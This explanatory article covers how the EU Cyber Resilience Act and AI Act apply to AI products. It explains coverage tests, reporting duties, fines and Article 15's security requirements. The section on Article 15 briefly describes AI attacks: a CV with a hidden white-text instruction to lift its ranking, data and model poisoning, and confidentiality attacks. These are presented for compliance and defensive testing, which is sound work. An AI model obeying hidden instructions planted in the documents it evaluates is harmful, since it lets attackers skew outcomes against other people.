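# The EU Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act as binding security rules for AI

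## What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of manufacturers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or a network, along with the remote data processing that the product needs to function. These products include baby monitors, smartwatches, phone apps and operating systems. The EU's AI Act, also passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Some AI products fall under both laws. Both are EU regulations, so they bind companies directly in every member state without national implementing laws.

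The Cyber Resilience Act is based on the principle of "secure by design", which means that the manufacturer builds security into a product from the start and does not leave it to the user. A router that ships with the password "admin" fails this standard, even if the manual tells the owner to change it. For most products, the principle used to be advice that a company could ignore and still sell its product. *EU Commission's new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act*, from the policy observatory Digital Watch, describes the law's aim as making secure by design the default for connected products. The Act enforces this by restricting access to the market. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that wants to sell such a product in the EU must show that it meets the "essential cybersecurity requirements" in Annex I of the Act and put the CE marking on it. Distributors must check for the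 marking before they pass the product on, and national market surveillance authorities can order a product off the market or recall it. In exchange, no member state may require a compliant product to meet additional security requirements, on matters the Act covers, before it goes on sale.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in September 2022. The preamble cites two problems as the reason. Products had widespread vulnerabilities, and manufacturers supplied security updates inconsistently or not at all. Buyers also had too little information to choose secure products or use them securely. EU law already covered some products and some risks, but no law set security requirements for connected products in general. According to the Council of the European Union (2024), the European Parliament passed its resolution on the proposal on 12 March 2024. The Council, where the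 member states' governments sit, approved it on 10 October, and the two institutions signed the Act on 23 October 2024.

### From the risk assessment to the end of support

The manufacturer's first duty, under Article 13, is to assess the product's cybersecurity risks, document the assessment, and use it when planning, designing, building, delivering and maintaining the product. The manufacturer must consider the product's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable uses, its conditions of use (such as the network it will sit on and the data it will protect), and how long people are expected to use it. For each security property in Annex I, the manufacturer must record in the assessment whether the property applies to the product and, if so, how it has been met. If the manufacturer concludes that a property does not apply, it must clearly justify this in the technical documentation, which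 authorities can demand to see.

Article 13 also requires manufacturers to do due diligence on components they get from others, including open-source code that nobody sells. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in such a component must tell whoever maintains it and share any fix it has written.

Part I of Annex I covers the product itself. It sets a general requirement of an "appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks" and lists thirteen specific properties. The product must come to market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings that the user can restore by a reset. It must be able to take security updates and, where applicable, install them automatically unless the user opts out. It must keep out intruders, protect data against unauthorised reading and tampering, process no more data than its purpose requires, and keep its basic functions available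 under attack. It must have a small attack surface (the set of points at which an outsider can try to get in) and limit the damage from a successful attack. It must also avoid disrupting other devices or networks, log security-relevant activity, and let users erase their data permanently.

Part II covers how the manufacturer handles flaws after they are found. The manufacturer must draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the product's components. When researchers find a flaw in a popular software library, the company can use these lists to check quickly which of its products contain that library. But the law only requires the list to cover "top-level dependencies", so it may omit libraries that those dependencies themselves use.

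The manufacturer must also test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and distribute the fixes securely. Fixes must be free, unless a business customer with a tailor-made product agrees to other terms. Where technically feasible, security fixes must be released separately from new features. Once a fix is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and what users should do. In justified cases where publishing would do more harm than good, it may wait until users have had a chance to install the fix. The manufacturer must also provide a contact address for reporting flaws and have a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, under which the finder and the manufacturer agree on when to publish the flaw.

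These duties last for the support period, which the manufacturer sets to match how long people will probably use the product. The period must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. Each security update must stay available for ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later. For example, if a five-year support period begins in January 2028, a patch released in its last month, December 2032, must stay available until December 2042.

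Software companies that keep releasing new versions of a product may fix flaws in the latest version only, provided that users of earlier versions can upgrade to it free of charge and without paying to change the hardware or software they use with it.

### Who checks the product

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements. Who carries it out depends on the product's class. Most products fall into the default class, where the manufacturer can examine its own product and processes, compile the technical documentation, and put the product on sale without outside review.

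Annex III of the Cyber Resilience Act divides "important" products into two classes. Class I has nineteen categories, including browsers, password managers, operating systems, routers, smart door locks and smart home virtual assistants. Manufacturers may still assess these products themselves if they have fully applied a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that gives a presumption of compliance once the EU's Official Journal cites it. Common specifications from the Commission or a sufficiently strong European security certificate serve the same purpose. Without one of these, manufacturers need a notified body, an outside organisation officially designated to carry out such assessments. A browser maker may therefore need an outside assessor if the standards bodies don't finish on time.

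Class II is a much shorter list. It covers firewalls and intrusion detection systems, tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers, and the hypervisors and container runtimes that let several operating systems or isolated programs share one machine. These products always need an outside assessor, called a notified body. It can examine a specimen of the product and leave the manufacturer to make sure production matches it, or audit the manufacturer's whole quality system. Annex IV adds "critical" products such as smartcards and smart meter gateways. The Commission can make a European cybersecurity certificate compulsory for these, and until it does, the class II procedures apply. As an exception, makers of free and open-source software in the Annex III categories may assess their own products in either class if they publish the technical documentation.

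All this requires enough notified bodies. Under the Act, member states must try to have enough of them by 11 December 2026, a year before the main duties begin.

After a successful assessment, the manufacturer draws up the EU declaration of conformity and thereby takes legal responsibility for the product's compliance, even if a notified body was involved. Where several EU laws require a declaration, a single one covers them all. For high-risk AI systems, it can also contain the proof that they meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

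### How much security the duty guarantees

Most of a manufacturer's duties under the Act are to assess, document, test, patch and publish. The Act does not require products to be free of flaws, and its preamble states the aim as products with "fewer vulnerabilities".

The ban on "known exploitable vulnerabilities" at market entry describes a state that the product must be in, but it is narrow. It doesn't cover flaws that nobody has found, although the duty to test regularly makes it harder for a manufacturer to stay ignorant by not looking. Nor does it cover bugs that no attacker can use. Like the other twelve required properties, it applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable". Suppose a company learns, a week before launch, of a serious vulnerability in a library that its product contains. The company can record its reasoning and ship if the product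 never calls the affected function, but not if anyone on the internet can reach that function.

Manufacturers have room for judgement between those two cases. In the law firm Freshfields' reading of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act, they should time a fix by weighing the danger of the flaw against any real case for a short delay. The danger depends on the flaw's severity, how easily someone could exploit it, and the harm that would follow. A short delay might be justified if a slightly later release would close other holes too, or if an immediate fix would needlessly take a critical system offline. Two careful manufacturers could presumably fix the same flaw on different dates and both comply with the law, as long as each can justify its choice. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that market surveillance authorities and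 notified bodies are likely to look to it for a consistent reading.

The Act does not treat compliance as a guarantee of security. Under Article 57, an authority must act against even a fully compliant product if it finds a significant cybersecurity risk together with a risk to, for example, people's health or an essential service. The measures can include a recall. Whether a duty of this kind improves security in practice is a separate, empirical question.

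### Reporting an exploited flaw

One part of the Act, Article 14, has applied since 11 September 2026. It requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Under the definition quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), a vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher who breaks into their own test machine therefore does not trigger the reporting duty.

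A hypothetical manufacturer sells an AI assistant for laptops in Germany, France and Poland, and runs its security from Munich. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its security team concludes from a customer's logs that criminals have been stealing files through a flaw in the way the assistant opens attachments. According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation.

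- By 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March, within 24 hours, the company sends an early warning. It names the member states in which it knows the assistant is available.
- By 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, within 72 hours, it sends a fuller notification with general information on the product, the flaw and the exploit, the steps the company has taken, and what users can do in the meantime.
- The patch is ready on 15 March, so the final report is due by 29 March, within 14 days. It describes the flaw's severity and impact, the update, and whatever the company knows about the attackers.

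The company files all three reports through a single online platform that ENISA runs. They go to the German computer security incident response team (CSIRT), because the company takes its security decisions in Germany, and ENISA normally sees them at the same time. The German team passes the information on to its French and Polish counterparts, but can delay doing so in exceptional circumstances, for example while the person who found the flaw and the manufacturer are still coordinating disclosure. The reports do not go to the public. Separately, the company must tell affected users about the flaw and any steps they can take to protect themselves. If it is slow to do so, the CSIRT may tell them itself.

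For severe incidents, such as an intruder planting malicious code in the company's update server, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, but Article 14 sets no deadline for the fix itself. A company that needs six months to find any remedy therefore has six months and two weeks to submit its final report. The CSIRT can ask for an interim report. Annex I requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities "without delay", but it does not apply until December 2027.

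### Fines

The Cyber Resilience Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Annex I or of Articles 13 and 14. The percentage gives the higher limit when turnover exceeds €600 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €250 million. The limit is €10 million or 2% for most other breaches, such as a missing declaration of conformity, and €5 million or 1% for giving misleading information to authorities or notified bodies. Authorities must consider the gravity of the breach and the size of the company when setting a fine. The Act exempts the smallest firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and open-source stewards (foundations and similar bodies that sustain open-source projects) from all fines.

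Manufacturers might not face fines for breaching the reporting duty in its first fifteen months. The Act's article on dates gives early start dates only to the reporting article and the chapter on notified bodies. Read literally, it means the article on penalties applies only from December 2027, with the rest of the Act.

### The AI Act and the timetable of both laws

The AI Act divides AI by risk. It bans some practices outright. From 2 December 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments better known as the AI Omnibus, extends the ban to AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Most of the Act's obligations, including Article 15, apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as biometrics or hiring. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component in a product,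 such as a medical device, that falls under the EU product laws in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment. Some other systems have only transparency duties. For example, providers of generative AI must mark its output as artificial. Most remaining systems face little regulation under the Act. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many systems.

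The AI Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, and its main effect on the timetable was to postpone the high-risk rules.

| Applies from | Law | What applies | Date before the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Same |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | Rules for high-risk systems by use (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 |
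| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | The remaining duties of manufacturers | Same |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 |

The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards, common specifications and official guidance, and to delays in setting up the national supervisory authorities. The AI Omnibus argues in its preamble that keeping the original dates would have raised companies' costs more than those dates justified. The legislators also removed AI in machinery from the scheme at the same time. It will get matching requirements under the EU's machinery law, due to apply by 2 August 2028.

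The Cyber Resilience Act also depends on standards, because manufacturers of class I products who do not apply them generally need a notified body. Its main application date has still not changed. The European Commission repeated the date in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* on the day the AI Omnibus took effect.

Both laws are lenient towards products already on sale. A product that reached the market before 11 December 2027 is exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, except for reporting, unless someone substantially modifies it after that date. The maker of a camera from 2019 therefore has to report an attack on it today. If ordinary patches counted as substantial modifications, manufacturers would have a reason to leave old products unpatched. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes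 Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the industry's Cybersecurity Coalition welcomed the July guidance partly because it lowers the risk that routine security fixes bring disproportionate compliance burdens.

The AI Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before its rules for them start to apply, until their design changes significantly. The AI Omnibus clarified that this exemption covers the type and model, so once the provider (the AI Act's term for the party with the main duties) has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling identical ones. Only systems for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without meeting Article 15, if it left the design unchanged. Few software companies leave a product unchanged for that long, so how long the exemption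 lasts in practice will depend on how big a change must be before authorities consider it significant.

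## Which AI products the two laws cover

The Cyber Resilience Act covers an AI product depending mainly on how the user gets it, while Article 15 of the AI Act applies depending on what the product is for. A coding agent that a programmer installs on a laptop therefore falls under the Cyber Resilience Act but not Article 15. A website that ranks job applicants falls only under Article 15.

### Software that runs on the user's side

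The Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a product leaves some doubt about whether online services count. The European Commission addressed this in its guidance of 27 July 2026, C(2026) 5252. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance treats software as a product if the user obtains it and it runs on a system on the user's side. Under the guidance, software that "executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user" is not a product on that basis alone (quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2026).

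A chatbot that people use only in a browser is therefore not a product under the Act, because the model and most of the other software run on the company's servers. The guidance does not count websites as products, even though they run some code on the user's device. The same chatbot is a product if the company packages it as a phone app or a browser extension, but not if it is a progressive web app, which is a website that users can add to their home screen like an app. So a company that offers only a website can stay outside the Act, however risky its service is.

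The NIS 2 Directive of 2022 may apply instead. It sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in important sectors, including providers of cloud computing services. It probably covers a company that runs a hosted chatbot, as a cloud provider, if the company is medium-sized or larger. A covered company must manage the risks to its own networks and systems and report significant incidents. But NIS 2 regulates the organisation and not the product, so it does not require a conformity assessment or CE marking for the chatbot. As a directive, it takes effect through national laws, which can differ.

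The Commission has put off explaining how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act fit together. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) lists this as a subject that later guidance might address. When the Commission published the final version, it promised only to consider further guidance as needed. The guidance's worked use cases on remote processing are a banking app, a smart thermostat, an e-reader, an industrial robot and a cellular network, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial guide. A chatbot maker has to reason by analogy from these cases.

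### The servers behind an installed app

A chatbot phone app is a product, but it may be little more than a text box, with the model running in a data centre. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the software in the data centre if it is a "remote data processing solution". CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* gives the example of a cloud service that lets people control a smart thermostat from its app. The guidance breaks the definition into three conditions, which the March draft explains in detail.

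1. The processing must happen at a distance. A data centre meets this condition, whether the company owns the servers or rents them.
2. The product must be unable to perform one of its functions without the processing. A chatbot app can't answer questions without its model. Any function counts, not only the main one, so servers that log users in or synchronise their conversations also qualify. Servers that only collect usage statistics do not.
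3. The manufacturer must have designed and developed the software, or had someone else do so under its responsibility. A company that built its own model and the software that runs it meets this condition.

This app meets all three conditions, so the software that runs the model is part of the product, and the essential cybersecurity requirements apply to both it and the phone app. The data centre's hardware is not part of the product, although the manufacturer must consider the risks it brings. The draft also excludes internal systems such as payroll and the pipelines developers use to build and test code. The computers that train the company's next model would presumably be excluded too, since the app works without them.

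If the app instead sends each question to a model that another company offers to any paying customer, the processing is still remote and the app still can't work without it, but the app's manufacturer did not develop it. Under the European Commission's draft, software counts as developed "under the responsibility" of the manufacturer only if a supplier builds it solely for that manufacturer, to its specifications, and the manufacturer owns the result. A licence to use an existing service is not enough, even if the supplier modifies the service slightly. A lightly fine-tuned version of a standard model would probably not qualify either.

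The other company's model is then not part of the product. The app's manufacturer must treat it much like a bought-in component by assessing the risks, checking the supplier's security and building protections into the app. The security consultancy SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) reads the final guidance in the same way for a generic cloud storage service. The model company has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act for a service its customers only access remotely. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) had already argued that general-purpose cloud services fall outside the definition.

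Two chatbot apps that look the same to users can therefore have different legal protection. The difference also matters when the model changes. A manufacturer that updates its own model has to check whether the update is a substantial modification, which would legally make the app a new product. If an outside supplier replaces the model, even a major change does not count as a substantial modification of the app under the draft. The app's manufacturer may still need to revise its risk assessment, but it can do so only if it knows about the change. The draft encourages but does not require manufacturers to make sure suppliers inform them. This looks like a weak point for AI products, because a new model can react differently to the same malicious input.

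In a third common arrangement, the app's manufacturer downloads an open model and runs it on rented servers with its own software. That software is part of the product, and the model is a component inside it.

When a user installs a coding agent on a laptop, the installed program is likewise a product, and the model in the cloud is part of it if the agent's manufacturer developed the model. If the agent runs entirely on the manufacturer's servers and the programmer opens it in a browser, the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply. The browser version may still have access to all of an employer's code, so the Act's coverage does not always match the size of the risk.

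### Open-source software and model weights

The Cyber Resilience Act covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Lewis Silkin explains that this includes charging a price, monetising the software through a platform, or requiring users' personal data for reasons other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. Accepting voluntary donations usually does not count. A company that gives away a coding agent to sell access to the model behind it is probably engaged in a commercial activity.

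The software must also be open source as the Act defines it, which means the source code must be public and the licence must let people use, modify and redistribute it freely. Some AI companies call their models open but forbid certain uses in the licence. Those models do not qualify for the open-source rules, and being free does not exempt them either, because the Act also covers products that a business supplies free of charge.

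It is harder to say whether model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, count as software. The Act defines software as computer code, and the March draft describes computer code as either machine code or source code. On a literal reading, a file of weights is neither. A company that sells weights with the code to run them is clearly supplying software, but one that sells only the weights could argue that it isn't. An authority might answer that the file is useless except as a component of software.

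Article 15 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, so it does not cover weights on their own, free or not. It does apply to a high-risk system built from free weights, because the Act's exemption for open-source AI systems does not extend to high-risk ones.

### What makes an AI system high-risk

The AI Act classifies a system by its "intended purpose", the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A hosted CV-screening service is therefore high-risk even though employers reach it through a browser.

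Some systems with a listed use are exempt from the high-risk rules because they pose no significant risk, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, a provider that relies on this exception must document its reasoning and register the system. The exception never applies to systems that profile people. Scoring applicants on their personal data is profiling, so a tool that does this would normally stay high-risk.

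A general chatbot is not high-risk just because somebody could use it to sort CVs. But if an employer adopts it for that purpose, Article 25 of the AI Act can make the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The employer then takes on a provider's duties, which may include showing that a system it did not build meets Article 15.

AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs a third-party assessment. The AI Omnibus narrowed this test. AI that only assists users, adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Third-party assessments unrelated to health or safety don't count either, so a smart speaker does not become high-risk just because its radio needs outside testing.

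The Cyber Resilience Act is not one of the product laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, so its product classes do not affect whether an AI system is high-risk. A smart home assistant may need assessment by a notified body under the Cyber Resilience Act, but this does not bring it under Article 15 of the AI Act.

### Medical devices, machinery and cars

The Cyber Resilience Act excludes several kinds of product that have their own safety laws, including medical devices, motor vehicles and certified aviation equipment. It therefore doesn't cover software for detecting tumours in scans if that software is a medical device. Article 15 of the AI Act does apply to this software if it needs a third-party assessment, as most diagnostic software does.

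That may change in part, because the AI Omnibus added Article 2(13) to the AI Act, which lets the Commission limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and duties in Articles 17 to 25 where a product law gives equal or better protection. The limit must not lower the overall level of protection. The aim, according to the preamble to the AI Omnibus, is to reduce duplication and paperwork. For example, if medical-device law already protected a device against tampering as well as Article 15 does, the Commission could waive the matching part of Article 15 for that device. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide which systems and requirements this covers. The power covers only products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, so the Commission can't use it to relax Article 15 for CV-screening tools.

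The AI Omnibus went further for machinery, moving the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Most of the AI Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to products under Section B laws. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's technical standards until equivalent ones exist for machinery. The European Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's text, so the new requirements may not be ready on time. Even if they are late, a factory robot with a data connection would still be subject to binding security rules, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not exclude machinery.

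AI in cars is outside both the Cyber Resilience Act and the direct reach of Article 15. Vehicle approval rules set separate cybersecurity requirements.

### The security duty for the largest models

The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, whatever product the model ends up in (Article 55). The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

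Article 55 does not define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to naming the kinds of attacker that their defences must withstand, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. They also commit to tracking where the weights are stored, restricting access to them and encrypting them. These commitments are mainly meant to prevent someone from stealing or releasing a dangerous model, rather than to prevent bugs such as one that shows one user another user's conversations.

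The code's security commitment does not apply to a model if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download. As open models improve, this exemption will cover more models. The commitment also ends for a model once its provider publishes the weights, because they no longer need protection from theft.

Signing the code is voluntary, and the AI Omnibus states that such codes give no presumption of conformity. Providers can still demonstrate compliance by relying on a code that the Commission has found adequate. Those that don't sign must show that they meet Article 55 in another way. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the Cyber Resilience Act, so a company that sells a chatbot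 app built on its own large model answers to both the Commission and national authorities.

### Services outside both laws' security requirements

In ordinary use, the browser versions of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fall outside both the Cyber Resilience Act and Article 15 of the AI Act. The same is true of image generators and coding agents that run entirely on websites, and of the hosted model access that AI companies sell to other businesses. Article 55 may require the provider to protect the model behind such a service, but it doesn't set security requirements for the service as a whole.

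The gap is smaller for the largest chatbots because their companies also offer installed apps. The servers behind an app count as part of it if they meet the remote processing test. If a chatbot's website uses those same servers, its users also benefit from the requirements that apply to the app. Users of a service with no app don't get this indirect protection.

The table applies the tests to the main cases, assuming that the general chatbots and coding agents have no high-risk purpose.

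| Product | Cyber Resilience Act | Article 15 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot used only in a browser | No; NIS 2 may apply to the company | No |
| Installed chatbot app with its maker's own cloud model | Yes, including the software that runs the model | No |
| Installed chatbot app with another company's cloud model | Yes for the app; its maker assesses the model like a component | No |
| Coding agent on a laptop | Yes; the cloud model is included if the agent's maker developed it | No |
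| Hosted CV-screening service used in a browser | No; NIS 2 may apply to the company | Yes |
| Commercial model weights for download | Yes if sold with code to run them; unclear for weights alone | No, but yes for a high-risk system built from them |
| Free, open-source model weights | No, unless supplied commercially | No, but yes for a high-risk system built from them |
| AI in a medical device | No | Yes if the AI is high-risk, subject to limits under Article 2(13) |
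| AI in machinery | Yes if the machine has a data connection | Not directly; matching rules are due under machinery law |

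## What Article 15 of the AI Act requires and how the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy it

A recruitment program that an employer installs on its own computers falls under the Cyber Resilience Act because it runs on the user's side, and under the AI Act because it evaluates job applicants. Its maker must meet Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act and Article 15 of the AI Act. Security work done under Annex I counts towards Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but not towards its accuracy and robustness requirements.

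### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout its life.

Accuracy is how often the system gets the answer right. The recruitment program would be inaccurate if it ranked qualified nurses low because it did not recognise foreign diplomas. The provider must state the program's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

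Robustness means coping with errors and unexpected conditions that aren't caused by an attack. The program would lack robustness if a CV in two columns made it skip the applicant's work history. Article 15 suggests backups and fail-safe plans as remedies. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased output shapes the system's later decisions.

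Cybersecurity means resisting people who try to change what the system does by exploiting its weaknesses. The program would fail this requirement if an applicant could reach the top of the ranking by hiding an instruction to the model in white text on a white page.

Article 15 names particular cybersecurity attacks, but has no comparable detail on what makes a system accurate or robust enough. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) likewise criticises the Act's provisions on robustness as insufficiently specified. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 duties. It classes 27 of these as addressing risks specific to AI, and the rest as duties to run a process or produce a document. Article 15 contains eight of the duties, six of them AI-specific. The counts of AI-specific duties are approximate, because the four people who did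 the sorting were all AI engineers or researchers from one institution and agreed least on that category.

### The attacks that Article 15 names

Article 15 also covers ordinary break-ins, such as logging in with a stolen password. Its fifth paragraph requires the provider to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of attack that exploit the way AI models work.

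- In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data that developers use to train the model, for example by adding fake hiring records that favour graduates of one university.
- In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a ready-made component that goes into the training, such as an open model that the developers download and train further.
- Adversarial inputs are inputs that an attacker designs to make the model err, such as the CV with hidden text.
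- Confidentiality attacks extract information that the system should keep secret, such as personal details from the CVs it learned from.
- Model flaws are weaknesses in the model itself that an attacker can exploit. The Act does not define this category, so it could cover many kinds of weakness.

### When compliance with one law counts for the other

The European Union's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), part of the Cyber Resilience Act, connects the two laws. Under its rule of "deemed compliance", a high-risk AI system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if three conditions hold.

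1. The product meets Part I of Annex I, on the security of the product.
2. The manufacturer's processes meet Part II of Annex I, on handling vulnerabilities.
3. The EU declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates that the product achieves the level of cybersecurity protection that Article 15 requires.

The rule applies only to products that the Cyber Resilience Act covers, so a company that offers CV screening only through a website can't use it and must show compliance with Article 15 directly.

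The AI Omnibus added the same rule to the AI Act as Article 42(3), which refers back to the three conditions. According to the preamble, the aim was to make the link easier to see without changing how the two laws interact. Article 42(3) therefore gives providers no new way to comply.

The third condition limits how much work the rule saves. Read strictly, it is almost circular, because a company can skip proving that it meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements only if its declaration already proves that the product is as secure as Article 15 requires. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act is worded slightly more softly, so that a product is deemed compliant to the extent that the declaration covers the requirements. On either reading, a product with ordinary security but no protection against data poisoning would not be deemed fully compliant. Under the same preamble, the risk assessment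 should consider AI-specific weaknesses and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights.

The main benefit to a company covered by both laws is that it avoids duplicate work. It can do one risk assessment, keep one technical file and sign one declaration. Its access controls, encryption, logs and patches count toward both laws, and it needs to add the AI-specific tests only once.

### A recruitment program under both laws

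Suppose a company launches a recruitment program in January 2028. The company built it by downloading an open language model, training it further on past job applications, and packaging it to run on an employer's own server.

The company begins with the risk assessment that the Cyber Resilience Act requires. It considers ordinary threats, such as theft of the CV database, alongside the five AI attacks. Adversarial inputs are an obvious concern because every CV comes from a stranger with a reason to influence the result. The company also records the effect on applicants' rights, because an attacker who biases the ranking can prevent other applicants from getting a job.

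Next the company gathers evidence. It might document where the training records came from and who could alter them, and test whether the program reveals personal details from those records. It might also submit 1,000 CVs with hidden instructions and count how many rise in the ranking. Article 15 sets no pass mark, so if 12 rise, the company must decide whether that is acceptable and defend its decision.

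The downloaded model is harder to vouch for. The company can check that its copy matches the one the developer published, but it can't check whether someone poisoned the training data. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They point out that the maker of the finished system is responsible for its compliance but may lack the information about someone else's model needed to prove that the system complies. The AI Act obliges makers of general-purpose models to inform the companies that build on them. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that this duty is so loosely specified that a model maker could meet it with little more than general caveats.

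The company can then assess the program itself, because the AI Act prescribes self-assessment for recruitment systems. Under Article 12(2) of the Cyber Resilience Act, that procedure normally covers the Annex I requirements too. Finally, the company signs a single declaration for both laws. Neither law explains how a declaration, which is usually a short form, can "demonstrate" a level of protection. Presumably it can refer to the test results in the technical documentation.

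Deemed compliance satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but the company must still prove accuracy and robustness. Accuracy is hard to measure for a program that ranks people. If the company measures it by agreement with past recruiters, the program scores well for copying their mistakes. For robustness, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists evidence such as stress tests, monitoring for changes in the incoming data, and deliberately breaking components to see how the system responds. The AI Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including those on training data and human oversight, still apply.

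The procedure changes if the product is on the Cyber Resilience Act's list of important or critical products. Suppose the company instead sells a locked-down browser in which candidates take a test that AI marks. The AI is still high-risk, and if the product's core function is that of a browser, the product is also an important product in class I. Article 12(3) makes an exception for listed products so that the AI Act's self-assessment does not replace a stricter check. The company therefore needs a notified body to assess the browser against Annex I, unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or one of their equivalents. It still assesses compliance with the AI Act's other requirements itself.

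### The nine days between the start dates

Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. The Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, including Article 12, nine days later, from 11 December. Without the AI Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules, the gap would have been sixteen months.

If the recruitment company launches on 3 December, it must meet Article 15, but the rule that would let it use its Cyber Resilience Act declaration to show this does not apply until 11 December. Article 42(3) of the AI Act doesn't help, because it depends on the conditions in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act. The company could draw up the declaration early, but neither law makes clear whether an early one counts. On a cautious reading, it must show compliance with Article 15 directly. It could use the same tests and documents, so the gap creates more legal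 uncertainty than extra work, and launching on or after 11 December would avoid it. High-risk AI in regulated products is unaffected, since Article 15 applies to it only from August 2028.

### One company's preparation

The case study *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos et al., 2026) describes how Clone Systems, a security company in Cyprus, prepared a product called SEUXDR for compliance. The product collects security logs from an organisation's computers. A language model reads the resulting alerts and chooses responses, which software on those computers can carry out. Six engineers started the project in October 2025 and followed six steps.

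1. They decided what counted as the product, leaving out customers' operating systems and log sources, and placed it in class I of the important products.
2. They registered each component separately, including the AI component.
3. They produced evidence by running scanners that listed the software's components and searched for flaws, and added existing records such as tests of the AI's kill switch.
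4. They linked each risk to safeguards, company policies and the Act's requirements.
5. They listed what was missing, with a person responsible and a deadline for each item.
6. They exported a set of reports for management to use in deciding whether the product conforms.

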